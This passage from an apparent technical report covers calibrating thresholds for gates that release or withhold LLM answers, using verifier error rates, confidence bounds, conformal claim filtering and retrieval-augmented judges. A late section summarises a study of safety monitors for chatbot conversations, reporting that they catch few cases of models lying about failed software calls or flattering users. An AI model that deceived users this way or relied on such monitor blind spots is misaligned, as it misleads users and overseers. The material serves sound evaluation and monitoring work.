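An operator can use their scoring to decide when to stop making attempts. If a wrong answer subtracts *C* times as much from the score as a correct one adds, another attempt raises the score only if fewer than 1/(1 + *C*) of the answers it adds are wrong. When *C* is 4, that limit is 20%. In the table above, the second attempt is barely worthwhile and the third isn't. To apply this rule, the museum would need to record which attempt produced each released answer and estimate each attempt's error rate separately.

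The code study is two years old and used unit tests as judges, but newer work on written answers suggests the same conclusion. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) had experts recheck mathematical solutions that an automatic verifier had accepted, grouped by how many attempts the model needed before one passed.

| Who rechecked the accepted solutions | 2 attempts | 3–4 attempts | 5–8 attempts |
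|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 28% wrong | 35% wrong | 49% wrong |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-32B | 11.8% wrong | 18.4% wrong | 24.4% wrong |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 6.7% wrong | 9.5% wrong | 12.6% wrong |

Some of these solutions may reach the right final answer by bad reasoning, which might be acceptable in a museum's chatbot. The gap between the rows matters more for a gate, because an operator who used Qwen2.5-72B to audit the loop would have seen about a quarter of the errors that people found.

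*Dual Optimal* (2026) worked with text closer to ordinary writing, using a retry loop to build a dataset of written replies. GPT-4.1-nano checked each item, including whether it was faithful to its reference, and the system regenerated those that failed. Filtering removed 8.8% of items. Human auditors found hallucinations in up to 10.8% of a sample of the remaining items. That figure is the sum of three error types that may overlap, so the true share could be lower. The LLM judge reported more errors than the human auditors did, the reverse of what Rao and colleagues found.

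Verifier errors also cluster across attempts at the same question. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, had Qwen2.5-1.5B answer 24,998 maths questions eight times each and scored the answers with rule-based programs. Within a group of eight, the programs' errors had a correlation of 0.53. The standard formula for the number of independent observations that *n* correlated ones are worth is

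*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

which gives 8/(1 + 7 × 0.53), or 1.7. The correlation was 0.69 for answers containing square roots and about zero for answers that only had a unit attached. Rule-based checkers tend to reject correct answers written in an unexpected form, and a program that can't read one square root probably can't read the next, so retrying may not even restore much coverage.

Xin's result comes from a small model and answer-matching programs, so 1.7 isn't an estimate for an LLM judge. Some of the correlation may also come from certain questions being hard, an effect Xin didn't separate out. Whatever the cause, eight attempts at one visitor's question shouldn't count as eight labelled outputs when testing a gate.

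Retrying with a different generator helps less than it might seem. Iyengar found that Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B tend to fail on the same maths problems, so mixing their answers raised success by 1.6 points, rather than the 5 points expected if their failures were independent.

Another option is to generate several answers and release the one with the highest score. The error rate then depends on how often the highest-scoring answers are wrong. On MATH-500, choosing by a combined score from many judges and reward models gave the right answer 86 to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for picking at random among the answers a judge accepted. On GPQA, the same method was right about 43% of the time, below the 46 to 49% that Iyengar got with a single judge call. If shared errors score as high as the best correct answers, generating more candidates gives the gate more chances to release one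 of those errors.

Retrying works better when the next attempt has evidence that the first lacked. In the cardiology study, GPT-5.4 answered from memory, GPT-4.1-mini checked each claim against passages from the clinical guidelines, and the system rewrote the claims that failed. This reduced genuine errors in the final answers to 1.7%, which the researchers describe as a drop of roughly an order of magnitude. The loop ended with no remaining objections in 85 to 95% of cases, but that didn't guarantee the answers were correct. Rewriting had introduced 35% of the genuine errors in the final answers, so a gate with such a loop has to test the rewritten answers as well as the originals.

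## Setting the threshold and keeping its guarantee valid

The base error rate and the judge's blind spot limit what any threshold can achieve. Within those limits, the operator wants the threshold that releases the most answers while keeping selective risk (the share of released answers that are wrong) below the target. But the operator can measure risk only on a labelled sample, and a threshold can look safe on that sample by luck.

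### From labelled outputs to a threshold

1. Score every output in the calibration set with the judge that the gate will use.
2. Write down a short list of candidate thresholds before looking at the labels.
3. At each candidate, count the outputs that the gate would release (*n*) and the wrong ones among them (*k*).
4. Calculate an upper limit on the true risk from *n* and *k*, allowing for the number of candidates.
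5. Discard the candidates whose limit is above the target, and choose the remaining one that releases the most.

Suppose that at one threshold the gate releases 300 answers and 8 of them are wrong. The observed risk is 2.7%, but a gate with a true risk of 4% would do that well about 15% of the time. The upper limit *U* is the risk at which a result this good would have only a 5% chance:

P(at most *k* errors in *n* answers, if the risk is *U*) = 0.05

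For 8 errors in 300, *U* is about 4.8%, so the gate narrowly meets a 5% target. A spreadsheet can calculate this limit, known as the Clopper–Pearson bound, with BETA.INV(0.95, *k* + 1, *n* − *k*).

Here is an invented example with 400 calibration answers and five candidate thresholds.

| Threshold | Released | Wrong | Observed risk | Upper limit, one candidate | Upper limit, five candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
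| 0.5 | 350 | 18 | 5.1% | 7.5% | 8.6% |
| 0.6 | 330 | 12 | 3.6% | 5.8% | 6.8% |
| 0.7 | 300 | 8 | 2.7% | 4.8% | 5.7% |
| 0.8 | 240 | 4 | 1.7% | 3.8% | 4.8% |
| 0.9 | 150 | 2 | 1.3% | 4.1% | 5.5% |

The 95% confidence holds for a single threshold that the operator picked in advance. With five candidates, the operator can divide the permitted 5% chance of error equally among them, as with slices, leaving 1% for each. The last column shows the results of this step, called the Bonferroni correction. Only the threshold of 0.8 meets the 5% target after the correction, so coverage is 60% instead of 75%. The strictest threshold fails because it releases too few answers to show that it meets the target.

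Testing the candidates in a fixed order can avoid this loss. The operator starts at 0.9, tests each threshold at the full 5% significance level, and stops at the first failure. In the example, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 pass and 0.6 fails, so the operator keeps 0.7 and its 75% coverage. This needs no correction because the procedure must wrongly pass the first unsafe threshold it reaches before it can approve any unsafe threshold, and the chance of that is at most 5%. The operator must fix the order before seeing the labels and shouldn't start with too strict a threshold. If the first threshold released only 40 answers, its limit would be 7.2% even with no errors, so testing would stop there.

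Skipping the correction can cause failures in practice. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) built PriceCheck, which checks answers to competition maths problems, partly by solving them again and comparing results. They tested 23 release rules on 15 splits of their data. With a 0.5% risk target and no correction, a rule passed calibration on every split, but the released answers exceeded the target in testing. With the correction, a rule passed on only five splits, and none of those exceeded the target.

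The correction sharply reduces coverage when there are many candidates. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* searches for the best pair of thresholds, which can mean a million combinations with 1,000 calibration answers. At a 20% risk limit, correcting for all of them reduced coverage from 74% to 30% on HotpotQA and from 82% to 5% on Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into Google. The paper leaves the correction out of its main results because the observed risk stayed below the limit without it. But those results are averages over 100 random splits, and some splits can exceed the limit even when the average does not. An operator can avoid most of the lost coverage by testing five or ten thresholds instead of every possible score.

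A score can also rank answers better than chance and still have no usable threshold. In the PriceCheck tests, the generator's confidence in its own answers ranked them better than chance, but no rule based on it passed at any target. With a 1.5% target, rules based on re-solving the problems released 76.1% of answers on average, while those based on a prompted judge released up to 71.9% and those based on a trained reward model up to 66.6%.

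### Using a classifier to label extra answers

People's labels are the expensive part of calibration. *Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models*, by Lee and colleagues, describes a way to add cheaper ones. An entailment classifier compares extra generated answers with reference answers and labels them right or wrong, and a smaller set of human labels shows how far to trust the classifier. The method rests on an identity that holds among the released answers:

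true risk = judged risk + errors wrongly accepted − correct answers wrongly rejected

Let *e* be 1 if an answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let *ê* be the classifier's label for the same answer. Then

P(*e* = 0) = P(*ê* = 0) + P(*e* = 0, *ê* = 1) − P(*e* = 1, *ê* = 0)

If the classifier labels 60 of 1,000 released answers as wrong, the judged risk is 6%. If 30 of those 60 are correct and the classifier missed 20 wrong answers among the other 940, then 60 − 30 + 20 = 50 answers are wrong, and the true risk is 5%.

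None of the three terms on the right is known exactly, so the method bounds each one. The large machine-labelled set gives an upper limit on the judged risk. The human-labelled set gives an upper limit on the errors wrongly accepted and a lower limit on the correct answers wrongly rejected. Adding more machine-labelled answers therefore makes only the first term more precise, because they can't be used to estimate how many errors the classifier misses.

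That matters here because an answer's release depends on two scores, the generator's own probability for the answer and a score that relies on the same kind of entailment score that produces the labels. The same mistake can therefore affect both the second score and the label, as with the museum's grouped answers earlier, and only human labels on released answers can catch it.

The researchers labelled 4,595 answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo by hand and set a 25% limit on risk with 98% confidence. Using three quarters of the human calibration labels and 10,000 machine-labelled answers, the method released 73% of answers, and 15.9% of those were wrong. A version that used all the human labels and no machine labels released 75%, so the machine labels nearly made up for the missing quarter. The 15.9% error rate is well below the 25% limit because the combined bounds are cautious. When a correct answer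 had to match the reference word for word, the procedure couldn't certify the 25% limit.

The guarantee assumes that calibration answers and later answers are drawn independently from the same distribution. The researchers acknowledge that this assumption can fail in practice. The binomial bound above has the same weakness, and collecting more labels doesn't fix it.

### Deleting claims instead of withholding answers

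Conformal claim filtering removes doubtful claims and releases the rest. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, tested it on biographies written from Wikipedia pages, on maths problems and on Natural Questions. It sets a threshold as follows:

1. Split each calibration answer into claims, score each claim against the source, and label it correct or wrong.
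2. For each answer, record the score of its highest-scoring wrong claim. A threshold at that score removes every wrong claim in the answer. If the answer has no wrong claims, record the lowest possible score.
3. Sort these numbers from low to high. With *n* answers and a target of 1 − α, take the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. In use, delete every claim that doesn't score above this threshold, and have a language model join the remaining claims into a paragraph.

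In the museum's earlier answer, the invented café claim scored 0.12 and the two correct claims scored 0.88 and 0.94, so the number to record is 0.12. With 99 calibration answers and a 90% target, the threshold is the 90th number in the sorted list. If a new answer comes from the same distribution, its number is equally likely to fall at any position in the order, so the threshold has at least a 90% chance of removing all its wrong claims.

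An empty answer counts as a success, which hid a much higher error rate in Rehman and Yeh's tests. Chen and colleagues also found that strict targets left many answers empty. They recommend reporting the share of answers that keep at least one claim, the share of those that are fully correct, and whether the remaining text still answers the question. A museum would want all three, since a reply can pass a test for errors after losing its only useful sentence.

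#### Small classifiers against language models

On the biographies, an entailment classifier that read the whole source matched or outperformed language models prompted to score each claim. The language models' performance rose with size in the Llama family, showed no clear pattern in SmolLM2 and fell in Qwen3. The table gives the estimated computation for processing 2,000 tokens.

| Scorer | Trillions of operations | Relative to DeBERTa |
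|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, an entailment classifier | 0.49 | 1 |
| RoBERTa, an entailment classifier | 1.6 | 3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 14.4 | 29 |
| Qwen3-8B | 32.8 | 67 |

The paper's estimates imply that DeBERTa is about 29 times as efficient as gpt-oss-20b, although the paper states a factor of more than 100. The real gap may be larger, because many of the tests averaged five scores from the language model for each claim. Averaging helped, as did asking for a number rather than a yes or no and including the source in the prompt. Asking for step-by-step reasoning or highlighted evidence didn't reliably help.

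#### Calibrating on another generator's claims

To test whether the guarantee holds when the generator changes, the researchers calibrated the filter on 50 labelled examples of GPT-4's output and applied it to answers from smaller models. The share of fully correct answers could fall below the target, especially when the target was high, and the drop was largest on maths. Calibrating on 50 questions answered by the model being filtered avoided this.

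Some entailment scorers stayed above the target when Qwen3-4B wrote the answers, but only by deleting many more correct claims. They didn't consistently stay above it on answers from Llama-3.2-3B or SmolLM2-360M. The change of generator may not explain the whole drop, because people labelled GPT-4's claims and gpt-5-nano labelled the others. An operator upgrading a model could easily make both changes too, by reusing old human labels and checking the new model automatically.

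#### Adding plausible errors

In another test, gpt-5-nano rewrote 10%, 25% or 50% of the correct claims into plausible false ones, keeping only those it rated as something a model might have produced. The share of fully correct answers fell sharply and missed the target. Even the 10% rate is demanding because the filter must remove every planted error, and 65% of ten-claim answers will contain at least one if each claim has a 10% chance of being replaced.

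The threshold rose when errors were planted in the calibration set as well. When a quarter of the claims in both sets were false, the filter met its target again but left far more answers empty. When only 10% of calibration claims were false and 25% of test claims were, the filter still fell well short of its target. Calibration can therefore account for a known increase in errors, but it doesn't make the scorer better at distinguishing plausible errors from correct claims.

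### What to do with withheld answers

The simplest response to a low score is a fixed message referring the visitor to the museum's staff. The system can also pass the question to a person, delete the unsupported claims or try again. Trying again with the same evidence tends to let more errors through, as the previous section explained, so it is better to look for new evidence first.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* tests a procedure for this. An LLM judge first decides from memory whether an answer is correct. If its uncertainty is above a threshold, the system searches the web for the question, adds the top three results to the prompt and asks again. If its uncertainty is then above a second threshold, the system abstains and flags the answer for a person. The table shows the percentage of verdicts each judge could keep on HotpotQA with a 20% limit on wrong verdicts.

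| Judge | Qwen3-8B's answers: memory only | Qwen3-8B's answers: with retrieval | Llama-3.1-70B's answers: memory only | Llama-3.1-70B's answers: with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0 | 14 | 9 | 34 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 74 | 27 | 47 |
| Qwen3-14B | 35 | 86 | 24 | 53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 85 | 2 | 27 |

The best judge depended on the generator. As a judge, Llama-3.1-8B nearly matched the best result on Qwen's answers but did worst on answers from a larger Llama model. Errors shared by the two Llama models could explain this, but two generators are too few to establish it. On another dataset, PopQA, the same judge tied for best on the larger Llama model's answers.

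Retrieval increased coverage in every row, but the new evidence may explain only part of the increase. With Qwen3-8B as both generator and judge, coverage was 5% from memory alone and 7% when the judge reviewed its own verdict. It was 57% when the judge received the retrieval prompt with no evidence in it, and 74% with real search results. The changed prompt therefore accounts for much of the gain. The paper overlooks this when it compares the 74% with "at most 0.07" for the versions without retrieval. An operator who adds a search step should run the same empty-evidence control before paying for searches.

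Search results also raised the judge's uncertainty on 14 to 29% of questions, depending on the dataset, so the step after retrieval needs its own threshold.

The 20% limit covers both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, so it doesn't limit selective risk, the share of released answers that are wrong. Suppose the judge keeps 1,000 verdicts, of which 200 are wrong, and 400 of the 1,000 mark the answer as correct. If all 200 errors are among those 400, half of the released answers are wrong even though the limit holds. A gate's calculation should include only the answers that the judge accepts. A gate that checks answers against a source should also skip the step in which the judge relies on memory and start with the museum's own pages. It could then search those pages again for any claim that scored poorly.

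### When another check may override the judge

Adding a search step raises the question of when to consult the judge and when to overrule it. Roh and Han (2026), in *CoVeR*, studied this in a system that searches repeatedly until a verifier decides that it has found enough evidence. Consulting the verifier after every search is expensive, so they added a cheap check of text similarity. For each claim the answer will need, the check finds the most similar retrieved sentence and calculates

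margin = 1 − highest similarity

If the largest margin is above 0.16, at least one claim has nothing close to it in the evidence, so the system keeps searching without calling the verifier. Otherwise, it uses the verifier to decide whether to keep searching. This rule removed 62 to 68% of verifier calls on two datasets and changed the share of exactly correct answers by at most 0.3 percentage points.

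The similarity check can detect when evidence is missing, but not when it is sufficient. For example, a sentence about an adult ticket is similar to a claim about a child's ticket but doesn't support it. When Roh and Han compared the evidence with the claims a deployed system would have, the margin separated supported claims from unsupported ones with an AUROC of only 0.68 to 0.76. When they tuned the check to be as safe as the verifier, it never stopped searching.

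A more ambitious use is to let the check overrule a verifier that has accepted the evidence too early. This can help only if the two make different mistakes. With a verifier trained for the task, the margin didn't separate mistaken acceptances from correct ones. Roh and Han explain that the margin and the verifier both depended on similarity between claim and evidence, so text that misled the verifier also passed the check. They had only 14 mistakes to analyse on one dataset and fewer on the other two, so the test can't rule out a small benefit.

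Results were better with an off-the-shelf DeBERTa entailment classifier as the verifier. Letting the similarity check postpone the classifier's early acceptances raised the share of exactly correct answers on HotpotQA by 2.8 points, to 26.0% (interval for the gain 1.0 to 4.8 points). The gains on the other two datasets were 1.3 and 1.0 points, with intervals that reached zero. With a prompted LLM judge, the gain was 1.8 points across all cases where the check intervened, which could be due to chance.

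A check that can only withhold answers never adds an error to those released, but it can still raise selective risk (the error rate among released answers) if it removes mostly correct ones. A similarity check might do this by rejecting accurate paraphrases and passing errors that copy the source's wording. The operator should therefore calibrate the judge and the extra check together as one gate, using labelled answers that pass both.

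### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A threshold's guarantee covers only inputs like those in the calibration set, so it would help to detect unfamiliar inputs before the judge scores them. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, tested such detectors on the related task of finding unsafe behaviour in chatbot conversations. They trained a safety classifier on about 85,000 conversations and tested it on seven kinds of failure withheld from its training data, including extreme flattery and lying about failed software calls.

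They combined the classifier with two detectors. One measures perplexity, or how poorly a language model trained on familiar safe conversations predicts the text. The other measures how far the classifier's internal activations lie from those for familiar safe conversations. If **x** is the vector of activations for a new conversation, **m** the average vector for familiar ones and **Σ** the matrix describing how the activations vary together, this Mahalanobis distance is

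*d* = √((**x** − **m**)ᵀ **Σ**⁻¹ (**x** − **m**))

A deviation counts more in directions where familiar conversations rarely differ. The system adds a weighted detector score to the classifier's score and flags the conversation if the total is too high.

With a threshold that flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations, the classifier alone caught 90.8% of familiar failures but, on average, only 38.8% of unfamiliar ones. Adding both detectors raised the average to 45.7%. This combination caught 70.0% of attempts to bypass safety training, but at most 2.2% of either kind of deception about software calls and 0.6% of insecure code. A group of five classifiers averaged 37.1% on unfamiliar failures, no better than one classifier, because their outputs were closely correlated.

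The detectors also flagged harmless text because it was unfamiliar. When Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili, the classifier alone flagged none of them, but adding the distance detector raised the rate to 98.4%. After they gave that detector 20 safe Swahili examples, the rate fell to 7.6%, and the system still caught 44.8% of unfamiliar failures. The perplexity detector's false-alarm rate was 10.9% from the start.

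At a museum, the distance detector might therefore withhold nearly every answer to the first visitors who write in a new language. It would be better to send those questions to staff, label a sample and add the correctly handled ones to the familiar set. The detector would then help the operator find the slices that need new labels.

Inputs that look familiar can also lead to errors. The resignation chatbot's false claim about two weeks' notice answered an ordinary question in ordinary words and repeated a common belief. A detector of unfamiliar text is unlikely to flag it, so the gate still needs a judge that doesn't share the generator's mistake.

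### When to recalibrate

Any change to the generator, the judge or the task breaks the assumption behind the guarantee, so each change requires new labels.

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| New generator | Have it answer real requests without showing the answers to users, then label them and choose a new threshold |
| New prompt for the generator or judge | Do the same, even if the change looks small |
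| New or heavily rewritten source collection | Label answers based on the new pages, and compare the false-accept and true-accept rates with the old ones |
| New domain or language | Send those answers to staff until there are enough labels for a separate slice |
| Changed acceptance rate | Label samples of released and withheld answers to find the cause |

A new prompt alone nearly tripled the risk in one of Salem and colleagues' tests, but a change in the source collection can be less serious. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* repeated its web searches after about three months and found that more than half of the top three results for a typical question were different. Yet at the old thresholds, average risk stayed below the limit and coverage changed by no more than about six points. The pages' quality as evidence had stayed the same, which a museum can't count on if it replaces its price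 list with one in a different format.

The acceptance rate is the easiest warning sign to monitor because it requires no labels. If a gate normally releases 77% of answers and handles 1,000 a week, the weekly rate will usually stay between about 74% and 80% when nothing has changed. A rate outside that range suggests that the questions, the answers or the judge's scores have changed, but it doesn't show whether risk has gone up or down.

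A steady acceptance rate is even weaker evidence, because it includes both wrong and correct answers. If the gate starts releasing more wrong answers and fewer correct ones, the rate may not change.

The first gate in this report released 770 of 1,000 answers, 720 of them correct and 50 wrong, out of 200 wrong answers in total. Suppose that after the museum rewrites its website, the judge accepts 45% of wrong answers and 85% of correct ones. The gate would then release 680 correct answers and 90 wrong ones, so its acceptance rate would still be 77%, but selective risk would rise from 6.5% to 11.7%. In a labelled sample of 300 released answers, the museum would expect to find about 35 errors instead of about 20.
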